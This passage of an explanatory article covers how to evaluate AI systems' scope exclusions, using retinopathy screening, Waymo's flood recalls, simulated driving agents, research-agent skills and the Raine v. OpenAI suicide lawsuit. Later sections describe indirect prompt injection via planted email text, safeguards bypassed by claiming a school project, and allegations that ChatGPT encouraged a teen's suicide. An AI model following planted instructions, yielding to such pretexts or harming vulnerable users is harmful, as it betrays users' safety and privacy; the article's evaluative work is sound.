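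None of this proves that a system rejects too much. Comparing its rejection rate with that of human graders on the same images is a quick way to see how much of an exclusion comes from the input and how much from the system. At Karlsburg, in a larger group of patients, an ophthalmologist could read the photographs of 70.9% and IDx-DR could analyse those of 66.7%, so most of the problem was probably in the photographs. In the Indian sample, the software found 20.9% ungradable, against 13.1% for human graders. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review, mentions a study with a wider gap, 36% against 16%.

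Differences between sites may be easier to fix than differences between patients. One Karlsburg nurse failed to get images from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%, although they may have had different patients. For a medical student, 46.9% of images were unanalysable on the first day and none on the fourth, but the rate rose to 18.8% after a 196-day break. An evaluator who finds that one clinic gets few usable images should ask about training before blaming the software.

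### Tests with cleaner inputs than real use

Studies sometimes exclude difficult cases before measuring performance. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, a 2019 study of Google's system on images from Thailand's national screening programme, started with 29,943 photographs. The software, a human grader or both judged 4,595 of them (15%) ungradable, and the headline comparison used the rest. The software's sensitivity was 96.8%, compared with 73.4% for the human graders, but only on photographs that both could read. Nurses in the Thai clinics then had to deal with unreadable photographs every day.

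This practice is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, another 2025 review, reports that the studies it examined lacked data on ungradable images. It cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies left such images out of their results.

How much an exclusion matters depends on how many images it removes. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) has "in real clinical settings" in its full title, yet included only gradable images. It excluded 259 of 7,454 photographs (3.5%), so the title overstates the study's realism only slightly. In the Danish study, removing the poor images raised sensitivity from 73.7% (14 of 19 diseased eyes) to 80.0% (12 of 15), but these are far too few eyes to measure the effect.

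Selection can also happen through recruitment or grading. The Danish practices recruited nobody over 70, the age group most likely to have small pupils and cataracts. Brant and colleagues kept only photographs on which three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the test set with a sample of real inputs on simple measures such as age, camera type and the share that the software rejects. If the software rejects 3% of the test images and 21% of the real ones, the test images don't represent those taken in the clinic.

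Measured accuracy can fall because the reference standard is stricter, as well as because the inputs are less clean. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten points above the trial result. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to selection in laboratory studies and partly to the trial's stricter reference standard, for which specialists took photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina.

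### When the system itself declines

A retinopathy system that rejects some photographs is making selective predictions, answering some cases and declining others. Typically, such a system scores each case for confidence or input quality and answers only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the system answers. If low scores are a good predictor of errors, it also lowers the error rate among the cases that remain.

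The risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off. For each possible threshold, it plots the error rate on answered cases (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage). At 100% coverage, the risk is the system's ordinary error rate. If the score has no relation to the errors, the curve is flat, and declining cases doesn't reduce the risk. With a perfect score, the system would decline every case it would get wrong before any it would get right, and the risk would then be zero.

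Suppose system A answers 60% of questions with 98% accuracy, and system B answers 95% with 90% accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 588 | 12 | 400 |
| System B | 855 | 95 | 50 |

A gets 58.8% of all questions right and B gets 85.5%, although A has the better headline figure. A may still be the better choice if errors do serious harm and someone competent handles the declined cases. It makes 83 fewer errors than B and declines 350 more questions, so it is better if an error is more than about 4.2 times as bad as a declined question (350 ÷ 83). Missing a case of severe eye disease is easily that much worse than an extra appointment. But if patients can't get to the appointment, as some in Thailand couldn't, a declined case may end up as a missed one, and A loses its advantage.

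It would be a mistake to conclude from two points that A is the more careful system. B might have a curve like this:

| Questions B answers, most confident first | Coverage | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 80% | 30 | 3.8% |
| 950 | 95% | 95 | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 125 | 12.5% |

With a stricter threshold, B would answer as many questions as A and make half as many errors. An evaluator should therefore ask for the whole curve, or at least for both systems' error rates at the same coverage.

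The nearest thing to a real example comes from Karlsburg again. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, ran IDx-DR and a competitor, RetCAD, on 1,716 patients, some of whom were probably also in the study by Hunfeld and colleagues. IDx-DR gave a result for 66.7% and RetCAD for 94.3%. Among patients with a result, IDx-DR caught 90.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and RetCAD caught 70.4%. (Counting unusable results as misses reverses the order, to 52.7% and 60.1%.)

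The team then imagined a screening programme in which an ophthalmologist sees everyone who has a positive result or no result. With IDx-DR, 900 patients would need an appointment and the programme would miss 2 severe cases. With RetCAD, 369 would need one and it would miss 13. IDx-DR, which has less coverage, is safer in this programme but requires 531 more appointments, or about 48 for each additional severe case found. Many health services would accept that, though perhaps not one with as few specialists as Thailand's.

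However, RetCAD has an adjustable threshold for referral, separate from any decision to decline a patient. When Poschkamp and colleagues lowered it, the programme missed 2 severe cases and needed 766 appointments, so it matched IDx-DR with fewer referrals and without declining more patients. They chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, so it might do worse elsewhere, and RetCAD's maker provided the analyses free of charge. Still, the result is a reason to doubt any claim that safety requires low coverage.

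Both systems check whether a photograph is good enough, not whether the diagnosis is likely to be right. RetCAD flags images that score below 25 out of 100 for quality, yet the images that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored 32 on average. Poschkamp and colleagues want such software to also report how certain its diagnosis is. The threshold should also be public, because it determines who gets a result. Google set its threshold in India to favour accuracy over coverage, and Brant and colleagues say that each institution could have its own.

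### Why coverage figures are hard to compare

Every coverage figure depends on a declared scope, and a company can raise the figure by declaring a smaller scope. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) makes this dependence a formal rule. An ontology is a machine-readable map of a subject's concepts and how they relate. In this method, experts use an ontology to define an "operational envelope", the behaviour they will accept from a system in a stated setting. They divide the envelope into criteria that a tester can judge from a single response, and weight each criterion by how much harm a failure would do.

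Coverage is then the total weight of the criteria that testers have judged, divided by the total weight of all applicable criteria. If three criteria have weights of 3, 1 and 1, judging only the first gives 60% coverage, and judging only the other two gives 40%. This measures how much of the declared scope testers have judged, not how much real use falls within it. An evaluator needs both measures, since a chatbot could have 95% coverage while most of its users ask about topics outside the scope.

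Hollek and colleagues say that two coverage figures are comparable only if they use the same envelope. Suppose one team declares that its chatbot is for measles questions, writes ten equally weighted criteria and tests nine. Another team declares that its chatbot is for all childhood infections, writes 40 such criteria and tests 24. The first reports 90% coverage and the second 60%, although the second has tested far more. The first team could reach 100% by deleting its untested criterion, which is why the method requires everyone to fix the envelope before testing.

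The method also keeps coverage separate from performance. In a hypothetical example, a public health chatbot has 62% coverage, and it passes 71% of the criteria tested, fails 22% and gets an undetermined result on 7%. Coverage is weighted by harm and the pass rate isn't, so their product, 44%, has no clear meaning as a share of the envelope passed.

The retinopathy studies have the same difficulty with scope:

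| Study | Share without a usable result | What counted as unusable | Second chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trial (Abràmoff and colleagues) | 33 of 852 patients (3.9%) | Software rejected the images | Retakes, then eye drops to widen the pupil |
| Karlsburg, IDx-DR (Hunfeld and colleagues) | 320 of 875 patients (36.6%) | No images, or software rejected them | None |
| Karlsburg, RetCAD (Poschkamp and colleagues) | 98 of 1,716 patients (5.7%) | No images | No eye drops |
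| India (Brant and colleagues) | 947 of 4,537 photographs (20.9%) | Software rejected the image | Up to three photographs per eye, then eye drops |
| Denmark (Krogh and colleagues) | 68 photographs (18.6%) | At least one expert judged it ungradable | Retakes, but no eye drops |

IDx-DR has rates of 3.9% and 36.6% in the first two rows. Much of the gap may come from retakes and eye drops, which the US trial allowed. Hunfeld and colleagues ruled out both in Karlsburg, to imitate a busy clinic with no eye doctor present. In the US trial, only 64.7% of participants completed the imaging on the first attempt, which is close to the 63.4% who got a result in Karlsburg.

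The patients also differed. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 and over with no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and the trial excluded anyone with previous laser treatment on the retina. The Karlsburg study included children as young as 8 and about a hundred people with records of laser treatment. The study's figure of 63.4% is a useful estimate for a hospital that wants to screen everyone, but it doesn't measure coverage within the use the FDA authorised.

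The fairest way to compare the two systems is to run both on the same patients under one rule, as Poschkamp and colleagues did. Even then, the systems' requirements affect the result. IDx-DR needs four photographs, two of each eye, while RetCAD can work with one photograph of one eye. Because of that difference alone, IDx-DR could not assess 35 patients, including any who had only one eye to photograph.

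## Testing what the system does at the limit of its scope

When IDx-DR rejects a photograph, the nurse sees that there is no result and can refer the patient. The software in the Danish study flagged none of the images that experts found ungradable, so a patient with an unreadable photograph could have gone home with a normal result. An exclusion affects who takes the blame for a failure, but it protects users only if the system, or someone watching it, notices that a case is excluded and responds safely.

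### The four outcomes

At the limit of its scope, a system can continue or stop, and either can be the right response.

| | System continues | System stops |
|---|---|---|
| Case is in scope | Normal use, which the guarantee covers | Needless stop: a late passenger, a blocked lane, an unnecessary hospital visit |
| Case is out of scope | Missed stop: a car in deep water, a diagnosis from an unreadable image | The exclusion works, if the stop itself is safe |

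A missed stop usually does more harm than a needless one, but needless stops can be far more common. Making a system more cautious reduces missed stops but adds needless ones. A risk-coverage curve shows a similar tradeoff between wrong answers and declined ones.

How sure the system should be before it continues depends on how bad a missed stop is compared with a needless one. Let *p* be the probability that the case is out of scope, *M* the loss from a missed stop and *N* the loss from a needless one. Continuing has an expected loss of *p* × *M*, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *N*. Stopping is better when *p* is above *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*). If a missed stop is 99 times as bad as a needless one, the system should stop at anything over a 1% chance of being out of scope. On a fast road, where a stationary car might get hit from behind, a needless stop could be ten times as bad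 as that, and the threshold would rise to about 9%.

Where the system stops also matters. During a storm on 18 November 2026, a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, reports that the car blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. Counting stops in front of water would make all of these look like successes. An evaluator should also record where the car stopped, how long it stayed there and whether other drivers were getting through safely.

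### Waymo's flooded-road recall

SAE International lists flooded roads among the conditions that may stop even a Level 5 car, but on 20 April 2026 a Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road and didn't stop. Waymo reported the incident to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to the filing, the empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, detected "potentially untraversable" water and proceeded at reduced speed. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the water swept the car into a creek.

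The car had detected the floodwater, so better detection alone wouldn't have fixed the problem. Waymo described the defect as affecting higher-speed roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water. The field for the cause is blank in the filing. The software may have treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger, but Waymo hasn't confirmed this.

Waymo imposed new restrictions on the day of the incident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 robotaxis, all of which Waymo owned. As an interim remedy, the company "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions in which the cars were more likely to meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It did this through weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. According to the filing, Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

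The new exclusion concerns the risk of a flood, which somebody has to predict. A burst water main on a dry day would flood a road without a weather warning, and the car would have to rely on its own response. The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) asked Waymo how a car would handle such a flood and got no answer.

Atlanta had its own flood on 20 May, a month after the restrictions began, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Waymo told the newspaper that the storm was unpredicted and that the flooding came before any flash flood advisory. It added that its weather monitoring used other inputs besides official alerts, but evidently none of them kept this car off the road.

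The next day, Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio had been suspended since late April. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. The company's remaining protection against floods was therefore to stop service across whole cities, including on roads that stayed dry.

In San Francisco in November, at least some cars did stop at the water. Several of them caused traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service there that day (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It later agreed to another pause from 23 November, before the rain arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The stops on Oak Street don't show that Waymo has repaired the defect, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads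 and nobody has published how fast these cars were going.

The final remedy remains unclear. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator's letter of 11 May, notes "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. Waymo had said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to KSL's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis over risk of entering flooded roads*, but neither the May filing nor the letter describes them. An evaluator should ask for the amended report before accepting that the cars can now stop at a flooded road.

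### Was narrowing the scope enough?

There is a good case that Waymo acted prudently. It could restrict the whole fleet within hours, whereas changing how the cars respond to water takes development and testing, and a rushed change might make them brake for puddles. The University of York's guidance also allows for such restrictions. Waymo described the restrictions as interim, so it wasn't claiming to have repaired the cars.

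One criticism of the restrictions is that they left the dangerous behaviour in place. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* says that a software patch "didn't work". Calling the change a software patch is a little misleading, because the filing describes weather controls and map changes, with no improvement to how a car responds once it detects water. The article also says Waymo made the change less than two weeks before the Atlanta flood, but the filing dates it to 20 April. The criticism still seems right, because the restrictions could work only if Waymo knew about the flood before the car reached it, and in Atlanta it didn't.

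Suppose the fleet would meet 100 flooded fast roads a year and drive into half of them. If restrictions prevent 90 of these encounters, the cars will enter 5 floods instead of 50. A repair that made cars stop 95% of the time would also reduce the number to 5, without cancelling any rides. With both, the cars would enter one flood every two years. Restricting the fleet first was therefore sensible, but it can't substitute for the repair, especially since restrictions are least likely to keep cars away from floods that arrive without warning.

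A repair can also fall short, as Waymo's first one for construction zones did. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving, then lifted the restrictions after making operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software to recognise and prioritise construction zones better, and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

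The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo then removed freeway trips nationwide. Over seven months the company had narrowed the scope, widened it, and narrowed it again, twice after a fix that proved incomplete. Before widening a scope, a company should have to show how often the car now stops where it previously continued. It can't show this with a period without incidents while its cars were kept off freeways.

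### Someone watching

Waymo also has remote staff who can help a car in difficulty. A passenger in the Atlanta storm told AJC that her taxi got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church car park. She said a customer service agent had to reverse it manually. Waymo replied that nobody can drive its cars remotely, and that its staff can only suggest manoeuvres and supply information. An evaluator should therefore find out what the remote staff can actually do, and whether the car will follow their suggestions when its own software can't interpret the situation.

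The test should also check whether there are enough support staff to meet demand on a bad day, because a storm brings many cars to the limit of their scope at once. A team that answers every request within seconds on an average day may be far too small on the days when the exclusion applies. The passenger whose car pulled over ten times in San Francisco eventually couldn't reach support, and guessed that too many people were calling.

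### Moving one factor across the limit

To test the limit, the evaluator picks one factor in the exclusion and varies it in small steps from clearly in scope to clearly out of scope, keeping everything else the same. The evaluator decides the correct response at each step before running any tests. Each step needs several runs, because a system may stop on one run and continue on the next.

For flooded roads, the natural factor is water depth. Waymo's defect also depended on the type of road, so the evaluator would repeat the whole series at different speeds. The results might look like these invented ones, for a car that should stop at 15 cm or more:

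| Water depth | Correct response | Stopped at 25 mph | Stopped at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | Continue | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 5 cm | Continue | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 10 cm | Continue | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 15 cm | Stop | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 20 cm | Stop | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| 30 cm | Stop | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

At 25 mph, the point at which the car stops more often than not is somewhere between 10 and 15 cm, which is about right. It makes 9 needless stops in 60 runs and misses 4. At 40 mph, that point rises to between 20 and 30 cm, and the car makes only 1 needless stop but misses 34 of 60. Someone who tested only at 25 mph would probably approve this car.

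The evaluator should record detection, slowing and stopping separately, because the San Antonio car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water and reacted to it.

### Driving agents that don't stop

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby used this method in *Beyond Infraction Scores* (November 2026) to test seven driving agents, programs that control a simulated car. Six had learned to drive from data, and the seventh was a rule-based "expert" with direct access to information about the simulated world. For each step, the team estimated the probability that the agent tries to get through, called commitment, and the probability that it gets through without touching anything, called competence. Plotted against the factor that varies, the two curves form a "failure-boundary profile", and a boundary is the point where a curve crosses one half. Where commitment is higher than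 competence, the agent attempts passages that it can't reliably complete.

In one set of scenarios, two parked cars stood on either side of the road. The team narrowed the gap between them from 3.64 m to zero in twelve steps and ran each step three times. The agent's car was 1.84 m wide. Allowing for mirrors and a safety margin, the team counted any gap under 2.30 m as blocked, which covered four of the twelve steps.

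In two other sets, the agent had to turn left across a stream of oncoming cars. The team measured the actual gaps and found 29 cases per agent in which the gap was too short to cross, so the agent should have waited.

| Agent | Stopped at blocked widths | Waited when the gap in traffic was too short | Mean driving score at blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 | 37.8 |
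| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 39.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first of three versions) | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 44.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 52.2 |

The last column gives the simulator's standard score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other violations. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all twelve blocked runs and got the highest score, because pushing through let it complete more of the route. BridgeDrive, which once shoved a parked car 55 m, scored lowest, so the score doesn't consistently reward pushing through. The score counts a correct stop as a failure to finish. A developer who selected agents by this score could choose one that ignores the limit of its scope.

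TF++ stopped at every blocked width but never waited for a gap in traffic. Good behaviour at one limit is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour at another. For example, a company can't establish that its car will stop at water by showing that it stops at barriers.

The agents that stopped correctly also made needless stops. TFv6 refused 8 of its 24 runs at passable widths. In another scenario, with a vending machine and two bins by the road, it refused 20 of 36 runs, starting with those in which nothing intruded into the lane. It may have been reacting to how cluttered the scene looked rather than to how much room it had. To check, an evaluator can hold the measured factor constant and change only the objects. Bulat and colleagues did this with fourteen objects, and TFv6 refused to pass only the vending machine and a plastic chair, each on two of three runs.

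### Averages that hide a lost stop

Bulat and colleagues propose a summary measure called decision accuracy, which avoids the main fault of the driving score:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed cleanly + share of blocked cases in which the agent stopped)

An agent that always stops scores 0.50, and so does one that drives cleanly through every passable gap but never stops. The expert scored 0.74 and TFv6 0.60. BridgeDrive scored only 0.26, although it had the fourth-highest driving score.

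The measure gives both errors equal weight, so it is a poor guide where a missed stop is much worse than the other error. The team's experiment with a simulated warehouse robot shows the danger. They narrowed an aisle in three ways, always leaving a neighbouring aisle open as a detour. They then trained the robot further on demonstrations from two of these setups and tested it on the third, where stacks of cartons narrowed the aisle.

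Before the extra training, the robot stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps between the cartons, but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at passable ones. Afterwards, one version of the robot passed cleanly in all 35 passable runs but drove into the cartons in all 15 blocked ones. Its decision accuracy, averaged over the three types of aisle, still rose from 0.34 to 0.50. An evaluator should therefore report the share of blocked runs in which the robot stops separately from the share of passable runs in which it passes cleanly, and repeat the test after every update, even one meant to improve something else.

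This kind of test doesn't take much computing time. Testing all seven driving agents took about 220 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 31 hours each. Bulat and colleagues point out that this may be too much for a small research team, but a company with thousands of cars could easily manage it.

The small number of runs is a bigger limitation. Even twelve stops out of twelve would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of 22%. To show that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300 runs with no missed stops. The simulator's results also vary between runs of the same scenario with the same settings, which produced driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, because small differences grow after a collision. It makes sense to use a few runs at each step to find roughly where the behaviour changes, and then do most of the runs on the out-of-scope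 side of the limit.

The labels also depend on judgement. The team labelled a 2.07 m gap as blocked, yet the first version of PlanT 2.0 drove through it three times without touching anything. When the team tried other safety margins, the best and worst agents stayed the same, but the ranking of those in the middle changed. Measured labels are still better than using a reference driver to decide what is possible. In a scenario with a vending machine at the edge of the lane, the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs although there was always room to pass, so using the expert as the standard would have excused every agent.

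None of these agents is a commercial product, and all the results come from simulation, so the results can't be used to predict where a Waymo would stop. Waymo could run the same test on its own software and publish the curves.

### Scope limits that agents don't read

A language-model agent, which carries out tasks by running tools and writing files, also has limits of scope, but they usually exist only as text. The agent can't act on them if they are in a document it never loads.

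*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 "skills" for research agents. Each skill is a folder built around an instruction file, for example on how to analyse gene expression or prepare a clinical report. At the start of a session, the agent sees only a short description of each skill. It loads the full instruction file when a task seems to need that skill, and opens reference files only if the instructions point to them.

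The library's README, which is written for people, sets limits on whole categories of skills. It describes the imaging and pathology skills as research-only and the regulatory skills as producing material for qualified reviewers, never certification decisions. But agents load the instruction file instead, and someone who installs a single skill by name may not see the README either.

Kassis and colleagues searched all 163 instruction files for wording that might limit a skill's scope, then read each candidate and counted it only if they could point to an exact clause. They confirmed an explicit limit in 10 files. This is a lower bound, because the search may have missed unusual wording. The other 153 skills aren't necessarily faulty, since a skill for drawing charts hardly needs a warning against medical use. The counts for sensitive categories are more informative. The team confirmed a limit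 in 5 of the 9 clinical and regulatory skills, and in 2 of the 6 for medical imaging, neuroscience and pathology. Nearly all the researchers work for K-Dense, the company that maintains the library, so they had little reason to exaggerate the gap.

The clinical reporting skill sets a useful limit. It marks its output as a draft not for clinical use, requires a verified list of source facts before the agent writes anything, and tells the agent to stop if the sources or a qualified reviewer are missing. These instructions give the agent a condition to check and an action to take, which a label such as "research-only" does not. But Kassis and colleagues warn that an agent may skip a stop condition, and they didn't test whether agents obey the ones in the library.

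An evaluator could test a research-only imaging skill in the same way as a driving agent, by varying one factor. Here, that factor might be how directly a request affects a patient's care. The requests could start with measuring tumours across an anonymised dataset, move to comparing two scans of one patient for a study, and end with advising whether that patient needs surgery. The scan and the tools would stay the same. This factor has no natural unit, unlike the gap between parked cars, so several clinicians should decide in advance which requests are out of scope. The evaluator should set aside any requests on which they disagree.

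The agent would attempt each request many times, first with the limit only in the README and then with the limit in the instruction file. If it stops no more often in the second set of runs, the developer needs a stronger control, such as software that blocks the output until a qualified person approves it. The evaluator should count an answer that recommends surgery as a missed stop, even if it includes a caveat.

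## Testing exclusions for misuse and adversarial use

A frightened patient who never saw the rules of a research-only imaging tool may ask it whether they need surgery. This breaks the rules, so the maker could call it misuse. Makers often exclude such cases with a single word, such as "misuse", "abuse" or "adversarial", which also covers a criminal who spends weeks breaking the safeguards. An evaluator has to separate these two people before judging the exclusion, because a guarantee may fairly exclude one but not the other.

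### Four people behind one word

| Who | Example | A claim that may fairly exclude them | A claim that may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attacker | An expert who works for weeks to get past the safeguards | "Gives correct drug doses in normal use" | "Won't help anyone build a weapon" |
| User who breaks the terms | A 15-year-old who claims to be 18 | "Gives adults accurate advice on pensions" | "Keeps adult content away from children" |
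| Ordinary user in distress or error | A parent who types grams instead of milligrams | "Resists attempts to steal the model" | "Gives the public safe advice on medicines" |
| Third party who plants text | A stranger whose email contains hidden instructions for an AI assistant | "Accurately summarises a company's own documents" | "Keeps your email private" |

Adversarial use is usually excluded on the grounds that the attacker is to blame, an argument that works best for skilled attackers. A company that promises correct drug doses in normal use hasn't broken its promise if an expert forces a wrong answer out of the system on the hundredth attempt. But this exclusion can go out of date, because once the expert publishes the method, people with no skill can copy it. If a claim does cover skilled attackers, a low reported attack success rate may not hold up, since defences with low reported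 rates have often failed against attackers who adapt.

A user who breaks the terms may mean no harm and may never have read them. A guarantee for an AI pension adviser can fairly exclude teenagers who lie about their age. A guarantee that a service keeps adult content away from children can't, because children who lie about their age are a large part of the reason for the safeguard.

Typing mistakes, misunderstandings and distress are part of normal use, not adversarial use, so a claim that an AI gives the public safe advice has to cover them.

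In an indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the AI system follows them as if they came from its user. The user is the victim and may have followed all the rules, which the attacker never agreed to. If an assistant reads email from strangers, a privacy guarantee that excludes planted instructions leaves out an obvious way for a stranger to breach the user's privacy.

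Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders was hard to interpret even though it named a group of people, which the word "misuse" doesn't do. A person can also move between these groups within a few months, which makes it even harder to decide whom an exclusion covers.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to TechSpot, and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

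Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT became their son's suicide coach and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company did nothing about them. They are suing for wrongful death, product liability and negligence.

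OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It attributed the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. The filing cites several of the company's terms:

- Users must follow usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", as PC Gamer reports from images of the filing.
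- According to Davies (2025), in *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*, OpenAI argued that he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protective measures.
- TechSpot adds that OpenAI pointed to a liability clause about relying on ChatGPT's output.

OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help.

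Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected to the argument that Adam broke the terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". On this view, ChatGPT was working as OpenAI had designed it during the conversations, so the company can't dismiss them as misuse.

An evaluator should assess each of OpenAI's arguments on its own evidence, because only the ones about the terms of use are exclusions. The argument about crisis resources is a claim that the system performed well. The argument about Adam's history is a claim that the harm had other causes, which could be true even if he had followed all the terms.

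Neither side's count, a hundred good replies or 377 flagged messages, gives a failure rate for ChatGPT. Judging its performance takes the full transcripts, to see what it wrote in reply to each flagged message and whether anything accompanying a helpline referral undermined it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the lawsuit quoted selected portions of the chats without enough context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and said in a December update that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

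The argument about bypassed safeguards depends on how hard they were to bypass. OpenAI's filing reportedly describes Adam getting past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions. Fortune (2025) reports that this also worked for researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, who posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT typically gave them warnings, but provided harmful material once they said the request was for a presentation or a school project. A child could invent these excuses, so using one doesn't make someone a skilled attacker. However, the group published its results in August 2025, after Adam's death, so they don't show what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT.

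The parental consent argument has a similar weakness. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so while Adam was alive it required parental consent without offering parents these tools. The later controls show that the company could do more about these users than write a rule excluding them, though they don't prove that the earlier product was defective.

In OpenAI's favour, the list of defences in its answer to the lawsuit is weak evidence of what it would emphasise at trial, because defendants usually list every defence they might want rather than risk losing the ones they leave out. It would also be unreasonable to treat every death of a ChatGPT user as a failure of ChatGPT, since some of its hundreds of millions of users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does.

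On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated this case with eleven other lawsuits over ChatGPT (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused the cases until a trial judge took over. By August that judge was Ethan Schulman, who approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

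On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reported 33 coordinated lawsuits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, says the families are still finding out what legal responsibility AI developers have. The misuse defence is therefore still one party's argument, which no court has adopted.

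A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. Under strict product liability, a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful, but this rule would not apply if the court agrees with OpenAI. The families could still try to prove negligence.

### Misuse that a maker should expect

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can't exclude "reasonably foreseeable misuse" just by forbidding it. Article 3 defines this as use that doesn't match the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. So the provider has to consider uses beyond the intended purpose it specifies.

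Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate and evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use, then reduce them, starting with the design as far as technically feasible. Warnings and user training are part of the remedy, but a provider can't rely on a warning where it could have designed the risk out. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

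Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and says in the manual that a recruiter must read every application. Recruiters with 500 applications and one afternoon will probably read only the top 20. This is misuse under the manual, but it is easy to predict. The company would therefore have to test what happens when recruiters rely on the ranking, and perhaps change the design so that they also see a random sample of low-ranked applicants.

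Article 15 of the Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, to a degree appropriate to the circumstances and risks. A provider therefore can't exclude planted text just because an outsider planted it. The high-risk duties don't apply yet and wouldn't normally cover a general chatbot like ChatGPT, but evaluators can still use the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse for any system.

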